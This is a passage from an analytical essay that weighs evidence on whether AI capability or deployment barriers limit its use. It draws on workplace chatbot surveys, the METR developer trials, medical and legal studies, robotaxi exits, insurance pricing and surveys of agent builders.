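Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who opens a free chatbot at a firm with no AI policy belongs in the last row but has broken no rule. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of the executives and senior managers in that survey used such tools themselves. Microsoft and BlackFog also sell products to companies worried about unapproved AI use, so they benefit from high figures.

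For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries how often they had done certain things at work. Counting every answer other than "never", 44% had used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 44% includes 13% who answered "rarely". People tend to underreport their own misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

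*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has the most representative data. It surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark through the national statistics office in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect. Among workers whose employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, 41% had used a chatbot at work at least once, but only 7% used one daily. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, so most of the unapproved use was neither approved nor prohibited.

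Chatbot use was much higher where employers officially supported it. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one daily. This may be partly because firms whose work suits chatbots are more likely to encourage them, though the study compared similar workers in the same occupations. The rest of the difference suggests a deployment limit, in which workers use chatbots less when their employer says nothing about them, even without a ban.

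### The MIT NANDA report

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies have official subscriptions (reported in Fortune, 2025).

The 90% is a share of companies, and readers often take it for a share of workers. If each worker independently has a probability *p* of using a personal chatbot, then in a company with *n* workers:

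chance that at least one worker does = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 workers and *p* at 1%, the chance is 95%, so a figure above 90% is compatible with almost any level of individual use. The 40% figure counts a company as having a subscription even if it bought one for a single department.

The sample is also small, and accounts of it differ. NANDA's notes describe interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, whereas Fortune (2025) describes 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Leaders can report that some of their staff use chatbots, but they cannot easily tell how many, particularly when staff hide it.

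NANDA's other famous figure is that only about 5% of companies' AI pilot projects succeed, where success means rapid revenue growth. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week would fail that test if the extra time didn't raise sales. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could do the tasks.

One anecdote in the report is more useful than its percentages. According to the Law Gazette, a corporate lawyer preferred a $20-a-month consumer chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool the lawyer's organisation had installed. A lawyer can judge a contract summary, and this one already had an official tool available. If many experts made the same choice, low use of official AI tools would be a sign that companies had bought the wrong product rather than that AI couldn't do the work.

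### Why the user's choice can mislead the employer

An employee who secretly uses a chatbot gets the benefit, while the firm bears most of the risk. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, call this "shadow adoption" and treat it as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another who cannot see everything the first one does. Suppose a chatbot saves an analyst an hour of work, which the analyst values at $40, but creates a 1% chance of an error that would cost the firm $10,000. The expected loss is $100, so together they are $60 worse off. The analyst still has good reason to use it if nobody finds out. Yang and colleagues also report that managers struggle to tell work done with ChatGPT from work done without it.

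The reason for a ban also helps show whether capability or deployment is the limit. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned chatbots in 2023 after staff uploaded confidential source code to one. That ban would have made sense even if the chatbot's answers had been perfect, so it was a deployment limit. The fact that staff evaded it was not evidence about whether it was justified. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the remaining Danish bans were concentrated in work that involves sensitive data, such as financial advice, or requires accurate facts, such as law. Bans in work that requires accurate facts may reflect a capability limit.

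A few people break strict bans at personal risk. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes three who used generative AI on their own laptops although their employers had banned it entirely. They are skilled enough to judge the output. But the chatbot may be worth more to them than to their colleagues, because they often find the alternative software slow and awkward to use.

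### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

Programmers should be good judges of AI tools, because they use them all day and can test their output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked this in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

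The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers judged the code itself reasonably well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up the ones they kept. But they misjudged the total time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Some said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. Their continued use was sensible if they were trading speed for ease, but an outsider would have been wrong to take it as proof of higher productivity.

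The trial covered large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, which left AI little to add. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools used in the trial are also nearly two years old.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving was larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI halves the time for 30% of the work and saves 4% on the rest, the overall saving is about 18%, but a trial would measure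 only 4% if developers held back the tasks where AI helps most.

Those refusals are a fairly strong form of revealed preference, since the developers gave up $50 an hour. But they don't show how much faster AI makes people. Developers in the first trial, in early 2025, were also confident that AI helped, and they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

More recent self-reports are higher still. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that the value of their work rose by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing when they weren't before. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, but the dashboard is worth only as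 much as an hour and a half of ordinary work. The researcher worked ten times as fast but produced only one and a half times the value of an ordinary hour.

METR treats the answers cautiously. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

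### Patients and doctors

Health is one of the most common subjects people bring to chatbots. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about it. Doctors use general chatbots too. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024, which found that 20% had used such tools in their clinical work and that some had used them to suggest possible diagnoses.

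In a trial led by the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help patients make better decisions (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

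| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. Many left out important details when they described the symptoms, and they often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. The chatbot alone did far better than people using it, so testing it alone would have badly overstated its value to patients.

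A doctor's job includes asking about what a patient leaves out and making sure the patient understands the advice. A chatbot that needs a complete, well-written case description cannot do that job under real conditions, so it is capability-limited as a replacement for a doctor, even if users' mistakes contributed to the poor results. It could still be useful to a doctor who knows which details to supply. The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves, and all three models are now several generations old. Current models may ask better questions, but only a new trial with real users could show whether they do.

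Patients can also have good reasons to use a chatbot that is no more accurate than a web search. It answers at night, costs little or nothing and doesn't make them wait for an appointment. We would expect heavy use from convenience alone.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers must cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent these cases. Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 decisions by October 2026, and that some involved errors in judges' own orders.

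The rising count depends on how many people use chatbots and how often somebody catches the mistakes, so it does not show that chatbots are getting worse. Measuring an error rate requires a controlled test. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so these rates exclude real cases that fail to support the argument.

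Even the lowest rate is too high for unchecked work. If a brief has 20 citations and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. To keep the chance below 1%, a model could get only about one citation in 2,000 wrong. A lawyer who checks every citation may still save time with any of these models.

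AI can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal texts and asked GPT-5, equipped with search tools, to find them. It caught 84%, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of the citations it flagged were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. In a real brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of the flags would be false, because there would be more correct citations to flag by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch.

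Lawyers have kept filing invented citations even though judges fine them for it, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that court orders, ethics opinions and training have not ended the problem either. Some of the lawyers told judges they had lacked the time to check. Other people who file such documents have no lawyer and no access to the commercial databases they would need. In law, then, people widely use chatbots for work the chatbots cannot yet do unchecked. Liu and colleagues tested no models newer than late 2025, so current models may invent fewer cases, though 1,264 of the matters in Charlotin's database date from 2026.

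### When use is better evidence

Repeat use is more informative than a first try. In Danish workplaces with no official support, only about one in six of those who had tried a chatbot at work used one daily. In Microsoft's British survey, 71% of employees had used unapproved AI and 51% used it every week. These results suggest that many people found little use for chatbots in late 2024 and that many later found a lot, though the Danish figure is for daily use and the British one for weekly use.

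Real payments also help show how much people value AI tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but they didn't have to pay. METR has suggested paying some people to actually give up access, which would show what they choose when money is at stake. It also suggests asking employers the survey question, since they gain most of the value.

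Experts who can judge AI output are the best source of evidence on its quality, as with the lawyer who preferred the cheaper chatbot. But METR's first trial showed that their estimates of how much time AI saves are not reliable.

If deployment is the limit, meaning that chatbots are good enough but official rules or a lack of guidance restrict their use, people who can judge the output should keep using them without approval, pay for them, and make few serious errors even when nobody checks. If capability is the limit, these people should try chatbots and then stop, or use them only for work they check, and errors should appear in unchecked work. For drafting, summarising and other low-stakes tasks whose results the user checks, persistent unapproved use is perhaps three times as likely under a deployment limit as under a capability limit. Observing such use would then raise the probability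 of a deployment limit from 50% to 75%.

Unapproved use is almost no evidence about whether capability or deployment keeps chatbots from replacing experts, because people would use a good assistant whether or not it could work alone. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1 in favour of a deployment limit raises its probability from 50% to only 52%. In legal drafting, measured error rates and continuing court cases are stronger evidence for a capability limit, perhaps 4 to 1, which gives an 80% probability that limited capability keeps chatbots from filing briefs unchecked.

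## What company exits, insurance prices and investment reveal

Carmakers, insurers and investors lose money if they misjudge AI, so they have far more at stake than an employee who risks a reprimand for using a chatbot. They also tend to know more than outsiders. A carmaker that owns a self-driving company can see its test results, and an insurer sees claims that never reach the news. But they are judging whether AI will be profitable, which depends on interest rates, corporate strategy and lawsuits as well as on what AI can do.

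A company deciding whether to keep funding a project can compare the remaining cost with what the project is worth today:

value today = *p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the resulting business, *T* is the number of years until it exists, and *r* is the annual return that investors demand. Suppose a project needs $5 billion more and has a 50% chance of producing a $20 billion business in seven years. If investors demand 8% a year, the project is worth $5.8 billion today, so the company should continue. The value falls to $4.5 billion if investors demand 12%, to $4.6 billion if the wait grows to ten years, and to $4.7 billion if the chance of success drops to 40%. The company should quit in all three cases, but higher interest rates are not evidence about the technology, and a longer wait or a lower chance of success could come from slow permits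 or a strong competitor.

### Argo AI, Cruise and Watson Health

Ford invested in the self-driving company Argo AI in 2017. According to Just Auto, Ford then expected *Level 4* technology to be broadly on the market by 2021. This technology lets a car drive itself without supervision in a limited area. In October 2022 Ford, which owned Argo jointly with Volkswagen, decided to close it and wrote off $2.7 billion.

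Ford's executives gave investors their reasons that day, some of which concerned capability (MarketBeat, *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Jim Farley, the chief executive, said Level 4 still needed breakthroughs in cheap, reliable sensors and in neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in complex cities. Fortune (2022) reported that Doug Field, the head of technology, considered a robotaxi for dense cities harder than putting a man on the moon.

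Other reasons were financial. Farley said the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4, but no one had found a business model that was profitable at scale. Even with working software, a robotaxi company would need depots, detailed maps, a huge fleet and human drivers for bad weather. Argo had planned to raise money on the stock market, but that had become much harder, and DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems* reports that Argo had failed to attract new investors. Ford had $32 billion in cash and could have kept funding Argo, but it preferred to put its money and engineers into driver assistance, which it could sell to more customers sooner. John Lawler, the finance chief, thought Level 4 was at least five years from becoming a meaningful business.

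When an analyst asked whether Argo had fallen behind, Farley said the combination of other reasons mattered more. A departing company has an incentive to say this, because shareholders forgive an industry-wide problem more easily than the company's own failure. Ford's missed forecast is better evidence. The company had expected the technology by 2021, but in late 2022 it still expected to wait at least five more years. Tighter funding can't fully explain that delay, so the technology had probably improved more slowly than Ford assumed.

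Cruise's exit began with a pedestrian crash in October 2023 that led California to withdraw its driverless permit. Fourteen months later General Motors (GM), which owned about 90% of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis. More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016 (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and said it would keep developing self-driving technology for personal cars.

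California took away Cruise's permit after one of its cars had dragged someone, which suggests a capability limit as well as a deployment limit. Cruise also had a worse crash record than its main competitor, Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports about 14 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos in San Francisco, and 59 to 64 for driverless Cruise cars. Cruise had 44 crashes and Waymo had 14, even though Cruise drove fewer miles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Different streets or hours might explain some of it.

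But GM gave competition as a reason for leaving. A robotaxi market can be competitive only if other companies can run robotaxis, so this is mild evidence that the technology works in the field as a whole.

In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its medical AI division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Unlike Argo, Watson Health attracted a buyer, but the sale alone is weak evidence about capability. A buyer can want medical data and software without believing that AI can replace a doctor, and a seller may want to concentrate on other products.

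Waymo's growth shows why it is risky to judge a field by the companies that leave. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. These rides show that a driverless taxi service is possible, despite the exits of Argo and Cruise. They don't show that Waymo makes a profit, so Ford may still have been right to leave.

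Some companies will leave a field even if its technology works. Suppose ten companies enter such a field, and each has an independent 40% chance of leaving because it runs out of money or a competitor gets ahead. There is a 95% chance that at least two will leave. If the technology can't work, at least two are almost certain to leave, so two or more exits are nearly as likely in either case.

### Insurance prices where claims data exist

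An insurer has to estimate what a car's crashes will cost:

cost of claims per mile = claims per mile × average cost of a claim

The best data on driverless cars come from *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and other researchers at Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. They counted third-party liability claims, in which someone else holds the insured car responsible for a loss, over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026) reports the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

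| Type of claim | Waymo claims | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with the newest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

Based on the percentages, average human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because Waymo had so few claims, the true reductions could range from about 77% to 95% for property and 71% to 99% for injuries, assuming the human rates are exact.

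Claims add information about responsibility to the crash-rate studies. A Waymo hit from behind at a red light counts as a crash, but the other driver would have little basis for a claim against Waymo. Waymo helped write the study, which is a reason for caution. But people who have suffered a loss have a strong incentive to claim, and may be more eager to pursue a rich company than an ordinary driver.

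Insurance prices can stay high even when robotaxis cause few injury claims. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts. (A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award.) If a company has 92% fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers but each claim costs 12.5 times as much, the total cost per mile is the same. A high premium might therefore reflect how juries treat robotaxi companies, even if the cars drive well.

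Insurers also struggle to apply one city's record to another. They usually blend a city's own record with the average across cities, giving the city's own record a weight of:

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the distance driven in that city. *K* is large when results vary a lot within each city compared with the real differences between cities. Jang applied this method to 648 federally reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles. The weight on a city's own record was 46% for Phoenix, after 47 million miles, and 12% for Austin, after 7 million. Waymo had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 5.6 across the four cities, so the blended estimate for Phoenix is 4.4. An insurer using it would price Phoenix as if Waymo crashed there 50% more often than it did.

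For cities with no record, Jang used a more elaborate model that draws on similar cities. Its 95% range for Miami was 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The model's central estimates for new cities, roughly 0.7 to 1.2, look too low because Waymo's rate was at least 2.9 in all four existing cities, so the exact ranges deserve little trust. But Jang is right that a new city or software version is a new risk, and that old claims are only partial evidence of it. A cautious insurance price for a new city can reflect this uncertainty even if the cars will drive safely there.

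The insurers' association NAMIC also wants more data before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. It asked for credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners in Arizona half price for miles driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driving software. It later extended the discount to Oregon and Colorado (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*). The car automatically reports which miles the software drove.

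Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's crash figures rather than its own claims data, so the discount is not strong evidence. Tesla's figures show 52% fewer crashes overall with the software, 63% fewer off the highway and 14% fewer on it. By those figures, a customer who used the software only on highways would get a 50% discount for 14% fewer crashes. Electrek reports that Tesla's own insurance business offers at most 10% off, only on some types of cover and only to customers who use the software for at least half their driving.

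Lemonade may also be using the discount to attract customers. Its premiums grew 34% to $1.55 billion, but it was still losing money, and claims were taking a larger share of premiums (Cueto, 2026, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*). Since a human supervises every discounted mile, we can't tell from the price whether the software could drive alone. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to Teslas with the older computer that Elon Musk says can never drive unsupervised.

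More informative insurance prices may be coming. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes insurers writing new policies for machines that standard liability cover was not designed for. Allianz Partners has agreed to develop fleet and liability insurance for Waymo's planned service in Germany (Browning, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, 2026). The most useful comparison would be between an insurer's per-mile prices for robotaxis and for human-driven taxis in the same city, once it has a few years of its own claims data.

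### Exclusions where claims data are absent

Malpractice insurers have no comparable record for AI that reads scans on its own, and many refuse to cover it. Works in Progress quotes standard contract wording under which cover "applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". The insurer Berkley has a broader clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Exclusions are spreading outside medicine too. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

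Insurers may refuse to cover even software that they think is probably good. Suppose an insurer believes there is a 90% chance that a scan-reading program would cause $1 million of claims a year, and a 10% chance that a hidden fault would harm many patients and cause $50 million. The expected cost is $5.9 million a year. If radiologists doing the same work would cause $3 million of claims, the insurer would have to charge about twice as much for the program, even though it would probably cause a third of the claims. The insurer would also need reserves for a $50 million year. Radiologists' total claims vary less from year to year because their mistakes are more independent of one another.

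More evidence could rule out the hidden fault, but the exclusion makes that evidence harder to collect. Works in Progress argues that hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports if malpractice insurance doesn't cover it. If no hospital lets software sign, insurers never see claims from software working alone and have no reason to change the wording of their policies. Silent trials could supply accuracy figures, but they produce no lawsuits, so they can't show what an error would cost. Exclusions can keep a good system verification-limited for years.

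An insurer can also add a standard exclusion without examining any product, so the same clause may apply to an excellent program and a useless one. An insurer's decision to cover one program and refuse another for the same task would be more informative.

### Vendors that pay for their software's errors

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR, has partly broken this cycle by accepting the risk itself. It provides a product liability policy and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the program's misclassifications. This *indemnity* is stronger evidence of accuracy than an advertised score because a vendor with a less accurate program would expect to pay more in claims.

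Suppose two vendors each charge $40 per examination, and each harmful error costs $200,000. If the first vendor's software makes one such error in 100,000 examinations, indemnifying clinics against those errors costs the vendor $2 per examination. If the second vendor's software makes one in 2,000, the indemnity costs $100 per examination, which is more than the vendor charges. Both vendors can advertise 95% accuracy, but only the first can afford to offer the indemnity, so a clinic that knows nothing about software can learn something about the two products from which vendor offers one.

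IDx-DR's indemnity is limited evidence. It applies only if the clinic follows the FDA's conditions, so it doesn't show how well the system handles blurry images. Patients who lose sight may also never trace it to a screening error, in which case the vendor doesn't pay. A small company with little to lose might promise more than it could pay, but the insurance policy suggests that an insurer was also willing to bear some of the risk.

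Companies that run their own robotaxis can't pass the blame for a crash to a driver. Waymo has put thousands of robotaxis on the road, so it risks large losses if they drive badly. Tesla is less exposed when its private customers crash, because they must supervise its software.

### Investment in Waymo and its empty miles

Waymo raised $5 billion in October 2026 and plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Competitors are also investing. Lung's *Uber to Offer Robotaxis in Houston With Lucid and Nuro* (2026) reported in June that Uber planned to offer driverless rides in Houston with those two partners.

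Investors can back a project they expect to fail. If success would return ten times their money and failure would lose all of it, the investment is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above 10%. The $100 billion that Farley mentioned in 2022 also included money for Argo and Cruise, so large investments have been a poor guide to which systems were ready. Waymo's latest investors could at least study hundreds of millions of driverless miles, which Argo's investors could not. But they committed their money before Waymo's freeway rides stopped in November (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*).

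Hubbard reports from state data that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, while its rides fell by 3% to 4.08 million. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, so Waymo drove 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70. If each mile costs the same, the cost of carrying a passenger one mile rose by 13%.

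Hubbard suggests three possible causes: Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or positioned them less efficiently while freeway service was returning after its pause. Having more cars than demand required would point to a commercial limit on deployment, whereas the freeway pause reflected a weakness in the software. Permits are a less likely cause, because California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in August.

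The extra empty miles don't seem to reflect worse driving. Collisions fell from 291 to 201 despite the higher mileage, and the rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters of data. Remote staff assisted a stopped car about once every 200 miles in both quarters, so empty driving also takes up their time.

Human taxi drivers also travel without passengers, so some empty miles are normal. If the share of empty miles stayed near half once demand and freeway service had stabilized, Waymo would have a serious cost problem even with perfect software. The next quarter's figures won't be a reliable test of this, because freeway service stopped again in November.

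### How far money shifts the odds

If capability is the limit, we would expect companies to give up even when they have money and permits, their competitors to fail at the same task, and vendors to refuse to pay for errors. If deployment is the limit, we would expect insurance claims to be low, vendors to accept liability, and a lack of funding, customers or insurance to hold companies back.

Ford's exit was perhaps twice as likely if Argo's software was far from ready as if it was nearly ready. Starting from even odds, that gives a 67% probability that capability was limiting Argo in 2022. For Cruise, the exit and the crash record together might justify a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives 80%. Neither exit should much change anyone's view of self-driving cars in 2026, because Waymo's record is more recent and more direct evidence.

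The Swiss Re study would be strong evidence by itself, but it covers many of the same cars and roads as the IIHS crash study, so it adds less new information. Treating it as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 against a capability limit lowers the probability of such a limit on ordinary streets in Waymo's four cities from 9% to about 6%. Waymo's new funding adds almost no further evidence, since investors can read the same safety data as everyone else.

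In medicine, the indemnity for IDx-DR is perhaps three times as likely if the program works well under the FDA's conditions as if it doesn't, which would lower the probability of a capability limit there from 50% to 25%. Malpractice exclusions are much weaker evidence because insurers apply them to good and bad software alike. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of a deployment or verification limit seems reasonable, and would raise the probability of such a limit from 50% to only about 55%.

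## Surveys of organisations that deploy AI agents

Asking people who work at companies is a more direct way to find out why those companies don't hand more work to AI agents. Unlike insurers and investors, employees can watch an agent attempt their own tasks. But their answers depend on their jobs and on how the question is worded. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) lists five published estimates of how common agents in production are. They range from 57% in a survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, to 2% in one by the consultancy Capgemini, which counted only use at scale. Surveys about obstacles can differ just as much, because "obstacle" is at least as vague as "production".

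### What developers say

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a July to October 2025 survey of 306 people who build agents, and interviews with 20 teams. The paper concentrates on 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. It concludes that reliability is the top development challenge, partly because 38% of respondents ranked "Core Technical Performance" first among five categories.

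The 38% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Every question was optional and only 29 people answered this one, so 38% is 11 people. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The survey also asked people to sort the categories from "most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment", and something can be important without being an obstacle. The categories also combine different problems. The top one covers speed, scale and computing limits as well as reliability, and testing shares a category with connecting to old software.

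The teams' practices are better evidence. About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the output. Interviewed teams said that errors increased as tasks became more complex, and that they often couldn't detect these errors quickly. One team's insurance agent, for example, gets feedback only when a claim later loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Another team lets its agent write bug reports but leaves the repairs to engineers. These teams were allowed to use agents but still limited them, much as Tesla kept its safety monitors in Texas.

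The 86 did not include companies that had abandoned their agents, and Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through agent-building events and professional networks. Many of the interviewed teams were using Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old.

A newer study suggests that the difficulty may have moved. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. As agents made code cheaper to write, reviewing it and evaluating the agents took up more of the work. The study names six challenges:

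- tests that teams trust merely because they exist
- code that arrives faster than people can understand it
- changes in an agent's behaviour when the model's provider updates it
- safety trade-offs
- knowledge that nobody has written down
- poor measures of productivity

Several of these concern verification, and none is a shortage of money or permission. Verification may therefore have become a bigger obstacle than capability since 2025, but the two studies asked different people, and Lyu and colleagues covered only software engineering. Their survey also asked respondents to rate prewritten statements, and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

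Another 2026 study, by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, gives an example of a verification limit inside a company. Of the 12 companies whose staff they interviewed, seven used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents narrow tasks and had people or tests check the results, and one ran several agents together. Four had experiments that went further than anything they used regularly. One of these companies, which works under safety rules, built a group of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions and drafted requirements. A person made only the final evaluation, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. But safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and a system whose output can vary from run to run could not meet that requirement.

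Developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) also reported lacking reliable ways to assess an agent's risks or check that their safeguards worked. Between December 2025 and January 2026, *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 17 reported low confidence because they had no reliable way to evaluate their products. However, about a third of the questionnaire was about evaluation needs, so companies were likely to report some.

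### What managers say

Managers give a different account. Deloitte-HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise* asked more than 100 senior executives, mostly chief executives and heads of technology, why AI had brought lower returns than they hoped. Half blamed organisation and culture, 47% execution and 39% technical constraints. The most common specific reasons were departments that don't cooperate (33%), a lack of quick wins (32%) and poor or missing data (31%). The report concludes that the main barriers are "organizational and executional, not technical".

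The numbers barely support the conclusion that organisational problems reduced the return on AI more than technical ones did. Executives could name several causes, and with about 100 respondents, the 11-point gap between organisation and technology could be due to chance. More than a third of them also could not estimate their return on AI, so they were poorly placed to say what had reduced it. Deloitte sells advice on reorganising companies, which gives it a reason to favour this conclusion.

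### What firms without AI say

National statistics offices survey far more businesses, including many that have never tried AI. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the US Census Bureau asked firms why they did not plan to use AI "in producing goods or services" in the next six months. Firms could choose more than one of 11 answers. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80.9% chose "AI is not applicable to this business". The survey received about 164,500 responses in all, but only firms with no plans to use AI were asked this question.

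The Bureau repeated the exercise from November 2025 to February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those it contacted (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The new question no longer mentions producing goods or services (reproduced in NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). In North Carolina, where results closely track the national ones, about 63% of firms with no plans to use AI chose "not applicable", 22% cited a lack of knowledge and 7% cited cost (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). The fall from 81% to 63% may partly reflect better AI. But the broader wording alone could have lowered the figure, because a shop that has no use for AI in making its products might still use it for advertising.

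The answer "not applicable" can reflect a capability limit or a deployment limit. A barber may mean that no machine can cut hair, while an accountant may not know that software can already do part of the job. Bonney and colleagues suggest that the answer may reflect a lack of AI applications for many business problems, and that this could change.

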